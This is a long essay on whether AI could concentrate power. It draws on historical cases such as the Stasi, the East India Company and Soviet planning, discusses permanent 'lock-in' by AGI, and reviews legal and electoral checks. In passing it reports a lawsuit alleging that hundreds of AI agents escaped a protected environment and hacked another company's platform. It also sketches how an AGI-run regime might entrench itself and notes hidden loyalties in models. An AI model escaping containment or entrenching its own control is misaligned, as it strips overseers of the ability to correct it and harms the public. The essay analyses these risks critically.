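Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. His broader complaint is that most AI companies reject a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent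 AI.

It is hard to tell how many people in the industry expect a handover to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation *The Silent Consensus*, the title of his November essay. He said in a lecture that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An unnamed employee of a large AI company told Teslo much the same thing in *Handing over humanity* (2026). Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's impression of a community with no clear boundary.

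Expecting a handover could help bring it about. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. A company that considers a handover inevitable has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not set the first limit or specify who would enforce it. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still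 monitor what AI models do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

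## How does this differ from control by bureaucracies, companies, planners and police states?

Governments, companies and secret police controlled large numbers of people long before AI, and many worries about AI orchestration repeat old worries about them. Each had limits, which often came from the people it employed and the information they passed on. AI could remove some of those limits and leave others in place.

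### The bureaucratic state

Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, described bureaucracy as rule by trained officials who work in a fixed hierarchy, apply written rules and keep files. Such an office does not depend on any one person. Weber pointed out that an invading army could keep a conquered country's administration running by replacing only the top officials. But he thought a ruler dealing with expert officials was like an amateur among professionals, because the officials know the files and can choose what to show him.

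Officials can apply a rule only to people they can identify and count. James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), described how states make society "legible" so that officials can do both. A tax collector who arrives in a village without surnames or standard measures of land needs a local guide, who may lie to protect the neighbours. If the state gives everyone a surname and registers every field, the collector no longer needs the guide.

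A register also leaves things out. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because they were easier to count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well, but yields in the second fell by 20% to 30%, partly because the foresters had cleared away the plants and insects that kept the soil healthy. Such mistakes can be far more serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* recounts how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests and the central authorities took grain accordingly, leaving more than 30 million people to starve.

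### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A century later, according to the historian William Dalrymple, its London head office still had only 35 permanent employees. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By 1803 it governed much of India and had an army of about 200,000, twice the size of Britain's.

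Distance limited how much the East India Company's directors in London could control. A letter took about six months to reach India by sea, so an official who asked London a question waited about a year for the answer. The directors had to leave most decisions to men there, many of whom traded for themselves and grew rich at the Company's expense. The sociologist Emily Erikson argues that this private trade also helped the Company, because captains free to pursue their own interests found new ports and markets.

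The Company also depended on the British state. When it needed a government loan in 1773, Parliament started regulating it. Parliament put a government board in charge of the Company's political decisions in 1784 and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813.

The Company's soldiers were its other weakness. When its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, all but 7,796 of the army's 139,000 Indian soldiers turned against the Company, by Dalrymple's count. That 94% turned fits the idea that soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do. British troops and Indian soldiers from other regions defeated the rebellion, and the Crown took over the Company's territory in 1858.

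### Soviet planning, OGAS and Cybersyn

Soviet planners told factories what to produce and who would supply them. The economist Alec Nove estimated that there were about 12 million different products. Nobody could plan each one, so the planners set targets for broad groups of products and left the details to factory managers. Managers hid spare capacity so that the next target would be easier to meet. A steelworks with a target in tonnes had a reason to make its sheets too heavy.

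In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network, later called OGAS, to speed up this planning. It would have linked a centre in Moscow to about 200 centres in large cities, and those to as many as 20,000 local computer centres and terminals. The Soviet Union never built it. The historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries, which wanted to keep control of their own budgets and information. The finance minister opposed the plan, and in 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, declined to fund the full network. The ministries then built separate systems that often could not exchange data.

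OGAS is good evidence that officials can block a system that would weaken them, even in a dictatorship, but we can't learn from it how well the network would have worked. Faster computers could have solved more of the planners' equations, but managers could still have entered false figures.

In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile, which was taking over many companies, hired the British consultant Stafford Beer to help manage them. In the resulting project, Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex, a teleprinter network, to a computer in Santiago that checked for unusual changes. The software alerted the factory first, and alerted the next level of management only if the factory had not solved the problem within an agreed time. Beer designed it this way to give factories as much independence as possible.

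When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, Chile's government used Cybersyn's telex machines to find shortages and direct the roughly 200 trucks it still had. People did this by messaging each other, with little help from the computer. By May 1973 Cybersyn covered just over a quarter of the nationalised companies, according to the historian Eden Medina. A military coup ended the project that September, so nobody knows whether a government under pressure would have continued to respect the factories' independence.

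### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was a secret police force with its own prisons. Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, gives its full-time staff as 91,015 on 31 October 1989, just before the Berlin Wall fell. The usual figure for its informers is 189,000, which rests mainly on Stasi statistics from the end of 1988. The country had about 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008):

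16,000,000 ÷ 91,015 ≈ 176 inhabitants for each employee

16,000,000 ÷ (91,015 + 189,000) ≈ 57 inhabitants for each employee or informer

By the 1980s the Stasi was the largest secret police force in the world relative to population, according to a summary of Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*.

The number of informers is less certain than it looks. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), a report by the agency that then kept the Stasi's archive, warns that the statistics count files, some of which lay untouched in an officer's cabinet for years. The agency examined all 144 surviving files on one category of helper in the district of Nordhausen. Thirteen contained no reports, and another 51 contained reports only on matters at work. The agency still judged that the errors were too small to justify leaving out whole categories.

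All this surveillance took a lot of work. The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. In the 1980s only about half of the staff did operational work, while 22% were guards and 6.7% were typists. That share would mean about 6,100 typists in 1989. From the 1970s the Stasi relied less on violence and more on "decomposition", which meant secretly destroying a person psychologically. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, reports an estimate that decomposition directly affected only 1,000 to 10,000 people. Some historians attribute this small number to the Stasi's limited resources.

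The Stasi's reports also followed the party line, a problem that more staff would not have solved. Leaders wanted confirmation of what they already believed, and many of the Stasi's own employees quietly lost faith in the leadership. When the opposition demanded reform in 1989, the Stasi surrendered. Spiekermann concludes that an intelligence service can prolong a regime's life but cannot stop people from losing trust in its leaders.

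### Digital platforms before AI agents

Platforms needed far fewer employees per person than the Stasi did. By Meta's figures, Facebook had 3.07 billion monthly users at the end of 2023, and the whole company had 67,317 employees. That is about 45,600 users per employee, compared with 176 inhabitants per employee for the Stasi. The comparison overstates Meta's efficiency, because contractors also check posts and users supply most of the information themselves. Facebook also lacks the Stasi's power to imprison people.

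A platform could rank people, connect them and exclude them, but people still did most of the underlying work, such as writing posts, driving cars and packing goods. They could also leave, at least in principle. Changing a search engine takes a few seconds, yet Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021, largely to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, evidently because it expected many people to keep the default. Platforms also had to answer to courts. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

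### What AI would change

Some features of AI orchestration appear in none of these cases, but others resemble the control that Facebook has over its users or that the East India Company had over merchants in Bengal.

| Feature | Earlier forms | AI orchestration | Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people must cooperate | Often tens or hundreds of thousands | Fewer, perhaps very few | Degree | Observed in single offices, argued for whole states |
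| How information reaches the centre | Mostly through people's reports, though platforms record it directly | AI also reads and interprets the records | Degree | Observed in part |
| Discretion at the edges | People interpret the rules and have aims of their own | AI interprets the rules as its developer trained it to | Kind | Argued |
| How fast a rule can change everywhere | Months by sailing ship, minutes on a platform | Minutes, or longer if the model needs retraining | None compared with platforms | Observed |
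| Whether rules punish or prevent | Both | Both, but AI can prevent more | Degree | Observed for simple rules |
| How easy exit is | From changing a website to crossing a guarded border | Depends on the alternatives | None | Observed |
| Whether control outlasts its holder | Offices last, but successors can change their purpose | AI might keep the founder's aims | Kind | Argued |
| Whether anyone can see who decided | Through signatures and files, which are often secret | Through fuller records, but the reasons are harder to read | Degree | Observed in part |

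AI could let a government monitor people with far fewer staff. Suppose a government wanted to read ten messages a day from each of 16 million people, and an officer needed 30 seconds for each message. It would need about 167,000 officers working eight hours a day, nearly twice the Stasi's whole staff. If AI could read a message for a hundredth of a penny, reading them all would cost £16,000 a day.

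The government would still need people to check flagged messages. If the AI flagged one message in a thousand and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the 160,000 daily alerts would take about 3,300 officers. That is a fiftieth of the original number, but these officers could still refuse, talk to a journalist or stop paying attention. The difference would be one of kind rather than degree only if AI also replaced nearly all of them and the police who make the arrests.

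Even if AI collected information better, people would still have reasons to distort it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, describes how Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, and how officials learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders asked AI for reports instead, officials could tell their staff to write documents that would lead the AI to produce a flattering summary. In a police state, people who expect punishment also hide their opinions, which leaves the AI with fewer examples from which to predict the next protest.

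The difference in discretion seems more fundamental. In unforeseen cases, earlier rulers could either apply a rigid rule or trust the judgement of an official who might have other loyalties. AI offers judgement without the need to rely on such an official. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that a language model could explain how China's economic strategy applies to makers of ball bearings, even if no leader had ever written about ball bearings. They also report that a senior American defence official wants Pentagon staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

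The centre might not gain as much control as this suggests. An official could reword a question until the model gave the answer he wanted. AI may also handle unusual cases worse than a person would. An official may realise from a strange case that the policy needs rethinking, while software may confidently treat the case as ordinary. That criticism fits older classification programs better than current models. An agency can tell a current model to refer odd cases to a person, although the model must first recognise them.

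AI can act on meaning, so it could hold back a message that hints at a strike without using the word. A wall or a simple filter can block only what its builder can describe exactly. Prevention is older than AI. The Berlin Wall was built to stop people from leaving, just as software can remove an option instead of punishing its use. AI would also not change rules much faster than platforms already do. Developers can change a model's instructions at any time, but they retrain their largest models only at long intervals.

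People's ability to leave an institution depends much more on what alternatives they have than on whether the institution uses AI. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, which is why its government built the Wall. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, thousands more East Germans left, and their departure helped bring down the East German government. Customers of an AI company face no physical barrier to leaving but may have nowhere better to go, as was true of many people who traded with the East India Company.

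Control that is hard to see or explain is also old. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the owners of grain elevators (storage buildings) bought grain from farmers in broad grades. They could then mix just enough good grain into poorer grain to sell it all at the higher grade's price. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical. Even Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, later said he had believed the Stasi had about 35,000 staff, although Gieseke finds this implausible.

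AI could leave a better record than any of these institutions did, if it stored every instruction and decision. Paper files have already helped victims of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Between 1991 and 2013, the archive that holds the Stasi's files received 2.83 million applications from citizens with a personal interest in them. Anyone who read German could follow an officer's reasoning in those files, but a record of an AI decision may show exactly who gave the instruction without explaining why the system chose one person over another.

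### Is AI one more institution?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think the study of AI should start with such comparisons. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, are ways for people to use what other people know. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a government statistic summarises a population. A language model does something similar with an enormous amount of text.

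Every summary omits something, and the omission may hurt some people more than others. Before 2008, central banks watched a few economic measures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues would therefore ask what an AI system leaves out, who gains from the omission and who can challenge it. They also worry that because so few companies own the models, those companies may keep most of the benefit.

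In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman describes states and corporations as artificial agents, an idea he traces to Thomas Hobbes. They can borrow money, sign treaties or contracts, and fight wars or lawsuits, and they can outlive everyone who works for them. In his view, people have lived with powerful artificial decision-makers for more than three centuries. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly classes machines, bureaucracies and markets as artificial intelligences, according to *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

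This view usefully corrects the idea that AI would take over from free individuals who now make every decision. But the precedent is only partly reassuring, because states and companies have always been made of people, who could strike, resign or disobey, and AI might replace those people. Danzig adds that methods of controlling markets and bureaucracies took centuries to develop, and there may be less time to develop them for AI.

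Farrell and colleagues also deny that large models are agents and compare them with library card catalogues. That comparison fits poorly now that companies sell AI agents. But their historical argument still holds if models are agents, because bureaucracies are made up of agents too.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI would do what the people at the top want. Dean Ball wrote in March 2025, shortly before he joined the White House, that a chief executive's order loses something at each level of management, whereas millions of AI agents could carry it out in unison. He noted that the technology was arriving just as the Republican Party was arguing for stronger presidential control of the government.

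Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than pass on orders, because they also have to balance conflicting aims. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to divide materials between weapons and civilian needs, and no formula could determine how many tractors were worth one tank. A leader with a million obedient AI agents would still have to make that choice or let them make it. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that AI will not make bureaucracies as easy to control as its supporters hope and its critics fear.

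AI can't remove conflicts between priorities such as tanks and tractors, but a ruler doesn't need the best possible balance between them to gain power. He may be satisfied with a poor one, as long as he chose it and nobody below him can change it.

### Could AI make control permanent?

Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator for more than 35 years and tried to arrange what would follow. He chose Juan Carlos, who swore to uphold the regime's principles, as his successor, and said he had left everything "tied up, and well tied up". Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977 with the new king's support.

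Death has often limited a ruler's control, because successors have aims of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could remove this limit. They concluded that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same aims for millions of years or more, which they call lock-in. If lock-in worked, it would meet the hardest of Stead and Hobbs's three conditions for extreme power concentration, which is that nobody can reverse the concentration.

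Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how such a system might work. The founders would write a constitution and create an AGI that understood it as they did. They would give the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all. As later AI systems learned and changed, the original AGI could be reloaded to check that they still followed the constitution. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, and treating their answer as final. It also suggests that a ruler might avoid the problem of succession by living indefinitely.

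The copying is the easy part. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a 1% chance of damage in a given year. If an engineer or a machine compares them every year and replaces any that differs from the other two, the method fails only when at least two go wrong together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

More copies would reduce this further. Computers already protect data in similar ways, which is good evidence that exact instructions could last for a very long time. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which would not be true if an attacker could reach all three.

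Keeping the instructions is not the same as keeping power. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling each year, from any cause, its chance of lasting *t* years is

(1 − *p*)ᵗ

To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need to keep its annual risk of collapse to about 0.01%, or one in 9,500. That includes the risk from invasion, revolt, sabotage and its own mistakes. No government has shown that it can keep the risk that low.

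The regime's annual risk of falling might decline over time, though, as it got rid of its rivals. If the risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the regime would have about an 82% chance of never falling. If it started at 1%, the chance would be about 13%. A regime could therefore last indefinitely without being perfectly secure, but only if its risk kept declining towards zero. These figures are only illustrations, and lock-in is an argument about what might be possible.

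It also depends on the AGI having the right aims and keeping them. People seem to hold their values as loose habits and intuitions, which experience can change. If an AGI held its values in a similar way, those values might drift as it learned. Having the original version check it would help, but an old model would then be judging newer and more capable ones, and may do no better than the human reviewers who failed to spot AI's mistakes. The regime could avoid the problem by forbidding better AI, provided nobody outside its control built any.

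When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a global institution could last, they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and let it defend itself. A single dictator would first have to defeat or outgrow everyone else, or persuade them to join. His AGI would also need machines that could mine metals, make chips and repair power stations without help from people who might refuse.

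Even a perfectly preserved constitution would need interpretation, because its founders could not foresee every question that might arise in 1,000 years. There may be no fact about what they would have wanted in a case they never imagined, but an AGI could still give a firm answer and enforce it. The regime would then be permanent in that nobody could remove it, but it might come to adopt policies its founders would have hated.

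Founders who understood this might allow later generations to change the rules. The US Constitution includes a procedure for amendments and has 27. A ruler who is certain he is right has less reason to allow changes. His AI could also do great harm without lasting for millions of years. If it enforced his policies for 50 years after his death, it would control most people alive at the time for the rest of their lives. Spain, by contrast, held an election 19 months after Franco died.

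## Which checks would still work, and which would need rebuilding?

Spain's voters could undo Franco's arrangements because the people who governed after him held a free election and accepted the result. Democracies also limit power in more ordinary ways. Customers leave a bad supplier, courts overrule ministers, workers strike and journalists publish what officials wanted to hide. Each of these checks depends on certain conditions. Customers can leave only if there is a rival supplier, for example, and a strike works only if nobody else can do the strikers' jobs. AI orchestration threatens some of these conditions much more than others.

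### Leaving for a competitor

Customers can still leave a company that uses AI, and open-weight models give some of them an alternative. Leaving is hardest when everyone uses the same marketplace or when an agent has learned its user's tastes.

European law covers some of this. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required the largest online platforms to let users take their data elsewhere and to let some rival services connect to their own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a broader right to move personal data they have provided. It does not clearly cover what a company has inferred from that data, and those inferences may be the hardest part of an agent to replace. A family could take its shopping history to a new agent, but perhaps not the old agent's conclusions about what each child will eat.

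Competition authorities can act quickly when a platform shuts rivals out, but they rarely do. In October 2025 Meta announced that other companies' general-purpose chatbots would have to leave WhatsApp's business service by mid-January. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban. By contrast, the US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. In that time, ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users.

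### Going to court

A court needs someone with a right to sue, enough evidence, and a defendant who will obey the ruling. There is still a defendant to sue when decisions are automated, as the Australian and Dutch benefits cases showed. Evidence is a bigger problem because people often don't know software decided their case.

The GDPR gives people some protection against important decisions made by software alone, including, in many cases, a right to have a person review them. A lender might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever a credit-scoring company's software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In California, rules that apply from January 2027 require businesses to tell people when automated systems make significant decisions about them. These rights are useful, but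 human reviewers often miss the software's mistakes.

Four nonprofit groups filed a more ambitious lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment inside OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

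The groups are using a California consumer-protection law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. That may be difficult, because the catastrophe they fear most has not happened. Courts are also better at addressing past injuries than at deciding how fast an industry should develop. But the case could matter if it forces the companies to hand over internal documents.

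Lawyers may also be looking for the wrong kind of harm. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that existing law treats AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, so regulators look for an injured person or a dangerous use, often after the design has shifted power. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without making them legal persons. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but calling AI an actor could give a ministry an excuse to blame its software. Robodebt's victims got their money back because the government was responsible for what its system did.

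### Voting

Among the checks, elections have the most encouraging evidence from 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the American midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs changed their tactics after a backlash in both parties. Hashim (2026) points out in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that one of them, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it had entered.

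Groups that favour AI safety rules did well in the US midterm elections. Anthropic had given one of them $20 million, so their success was not simply a defeat for the industry's money. Voters also passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside those measures and some local races, so the Democrats' large victory is weak evidence of what people want from AI policy. But Hendrix (2026) observes in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that candidates can no longer avoid AI.

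Democrats won both houses of Congress, which lets them investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. President Trump can still veto their bills, as Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes. Hashim's count on the morning after the election gave Democrats up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house:

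Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans

House: 290 − 261 = 29 Republicans

Hashim nevertheless expects a strong federal law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. For now, most American rules for AI developers come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect the midterms to end this patchwork of state laws. The California law covers risks of mass deaths and enormous damage, so it would reveal little about a developer quietly gaining power over its customers.

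A country could also keep holding elections that decide less and less. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, described such a scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from AI that favours the companies that made it. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger payments from the state. A few very rich people settle foreign policy and decide what the country invests in, and voters don't object because they are getting richer too.

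Little of this happened in 2026, when voters went against some of the richest donors in the country. However, they were often voting on data centres, which are easy to see. A biased model that helps a party shortlist candidates would be much harder to notice.

### Striking and reporting

A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. American dockworkers stopped work for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that limits automation until 2030. By then the ports may have better machines, and the threat of another strike may give dockworkers less leverage. Hadshar thinks manual workers could become more valuable for a time if AI replaces office workers first. She sees this as a chance to strengthen institutions while many people still have bargaining power.

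Some legal protections for workers would disappear along with the jobs. In Germany, employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 staff. If a company automated enough work to fall below that number, its remaining employees would lose some of their seats without any change in the law. A legislature could fix this by lowering the threshold.

Journalists need readers, as well as insiders who will talk to them, and AI could leave fewer insiders. In the interview with Hadshar, Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours mentioned a study from a few years ago that found most people still got their news from trusted mainstream sources. Hadshar expects AI assistants to take over much of the role of supplying news.

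She worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, who may have so much to read that they need AI to choose what deserves attention. If an assistant leaves one document out of a judge's summary, the judge has no obvious way to notice. Losing the press would weaken the courts too. The nonprofit groups' complaint cites The New York Times, BBC News and ABC News for many of its incidents, so their lawsuit depends partly on reporters having uncovered those incidents first. But AI can also help a small newspaper search a million leaked pages, which only a large one could have attempted before.

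### Would institutions have time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think existing checks would probably still work. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society only after businesses had built products around them and reorganised their work. In their view, better models don't remove these delays, so lawmakers and courts should have time to respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

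Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change. They consider existing institutions an important source of stability but say these need serious reform, which makes their latest position more demanding than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

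The adoption figures for 2026 mostly support them, because most American businesses still don't use AI and most of those that do only use it to help people with tasks. The evidence on self-improvement is harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has advanced rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but say that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Developers have released stronger models since that test in July. AI also does a growing share of the research at the leading developers, so the exception could become important before most businesses have reorganised.

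A good objection to the original essay is that average adoption is a poor guide to power. A country where most shops barely use AI may have one ministry, or one developer, that relies on it for nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something similar about crime in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change, and the same is true of a president who wants loyal software in one agency. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, makes a weaker case when it suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's readership, but it doesn't address the argument.

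Armies are usually slow to buy new technology. Hadshar worries that an army that avoids AI for years would get little practice at checking it, and might then adopt it in a hurry during a crisis. She points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years.

Her broader reply to the idea that institutions will adapt is that today's checks developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed. Suppose a regulator can review 50 changes to company policy a week, and companies used to make 40. If AI helps them to make 500, the backlog after a year is

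(500 − 50) × 52 = 23,400 changes

The regulator would need nine years to clear the backlog, even if nothing new arrived. It would keep all its legal powers, but companies could expect to act for years before anyone reviewed what they had done.

The regulator could use AI to work ten times as fast, or the law could forbid a change until the regulator had approved it. Companies would then have to wait, as drug makers do before they can sell a new medicine. Requiring approval would restore the check, but it would also delay thousands of harmless or useful changes, so a government would probably want to require it only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

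Speed is only part of Hadshar's argument. When Qureshi objected that almost nobody wants extreme power concentration, Hadshar replied that people may not recognise it in time. Outsiders can't easily learn who has the best models or the most computing power, and a war or mass unemployment would distract them. People who did notice might accept a share of the money instead of resisting. But she says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. She therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about what AI will become and how quickly organisations could adopt it.

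### Whom each remedy would restrain

Most proposed remedies take power from one party and give some of it to another.

| Remedy | Whom it restrains | Whom it may strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers for critical systems | Any single developer | A government that can replace a supplier who refuses |
| Agents that users can move and connect freely | Marketplaces and agent suppliers | Whoever sets the technical standards |
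| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Officials, executives and rulers | Whoever makes the law, and the developer who trains the AI |
| Published rules against helping anyone seize power | Users, and the developer if it follows them | The developer, who decides what is legitimate |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Those companies' leaders | The evaluators |
| Equal access to AI for legislatures and courts | The executive | The developers who supply it |
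| Taxes on AI, or public ownership of it | AI companies' owners | The government |

The effect of having several suppliers depends on how a government uses them. Suppose three AI models each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an illegal order, and their errors are independent. The chance that the order goes ahead is

0.1³ = 0.1% if all three must approve

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% if any one of them is enough

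With a single supplier, it would be 10%. Requiring all three suppliers to agree therefore restrains the government, while letting it use any supplier that agrees makes an illegal order more likely to succeed. The Pentagon turned to its other suppliers in this way when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. Requiring unanimity is more expensive, since the government must pay for three systems, and it also leads to more refusals of proper orders. It would work less well in practice than in this calculation, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

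Portable agents are further along. Anthropic released an open standard for connecting AI models to data and other software in 2024, and its main competitors adopted it. But the standard does not oblige marketplaces to accept connections, so a closed one could still turn outside agents away. Forcing it to admit them would give customers more choice, but it would also create more opportunities for fraud.

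### Training AI to refuse

If AI replaces officials who might refuse an illegal order, developers could train it to refuse such orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should obey the law even when their users tell them not to. This would restore some of the protection that comes from needing many people's cooperation. It would do little against a ruler who controls the legislature, because he could change the law first. The AI would also have to judge what is lawful before a court has ruled. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, ran for more than three years before the government accepted that its method was unlawful.

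Some developers have given their models rules about power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the people involved are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

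Publishing the rules for a model's behaviour lets outsiders check whether it behaves as its developer promised. But the developer can rewrite the rules, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover some models the company trains for specialised uses. A cautious model could also obstruct ordinary politics, for instance by refusing to help a party win a large majority.

Someone outside the company therefore needs to check what the training achieved. Evaluators can look for hidden loyalties, but so far they have mostly depended on developers' permission, which gives those who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. California's law requires developers to publish information but does not give outside evaluators a right of access. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people on both sides of the "normal technology" debate support auditing and legal protection for safety researchers,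 but they had seen no concrete federal action when they wrote. Hadshar thinks such audits would help against secret loyalties but do little about gradual disempowerment, while greater openness about what AI companies are doing would help with both.

### Who gets good AI, and who gets paid

A legislature can hardly supervise a ministry whose AI it does not understand. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment but closed it in 1995. Access to AI is cheap for now. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. But a legislature that accepts such an offer depends on a company it is supposed to regulate. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would be some months behind the best ones.

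Hadshar doubts that cheap access to AI would make people equal. A rich company could run millions of copies of its best model on a problem, while a parliamentary committee ran a few hundred copies of an older one. The committee might be able to check the company's claims with less computing power than the company used, because checking a claim is often easier than producing it. It would still need enough computing power to do the checking and the right to see the company's records.

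Sharing the income from AI is simpler to describe. In an economy that produces $100,000 per person, suppose AI companies' profits make up 20% of output and a public fund owns a quarter of their shares. If the companies paid out all their profits, the fund could give everyone

$100,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 = $5,000 a year

Alaska has made a similar annual payment since 1982, from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 its governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he could. Hadshar worries that people living on state payments would be vulnerable to such cuts, because without jobs they would have no labour to withhold in protest. Giving people shares would make the income harder to take away, though shares with as few votes as those Anthropic plans to sell would give them little control.

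Public ownership would also give a government a reason to protect AI companies' profits, and a national fund would do nothing for people abroad. Hadshar expects some redistribution within rich countries but fears that poor countries could get almost none.

### Would central control make AI safer?

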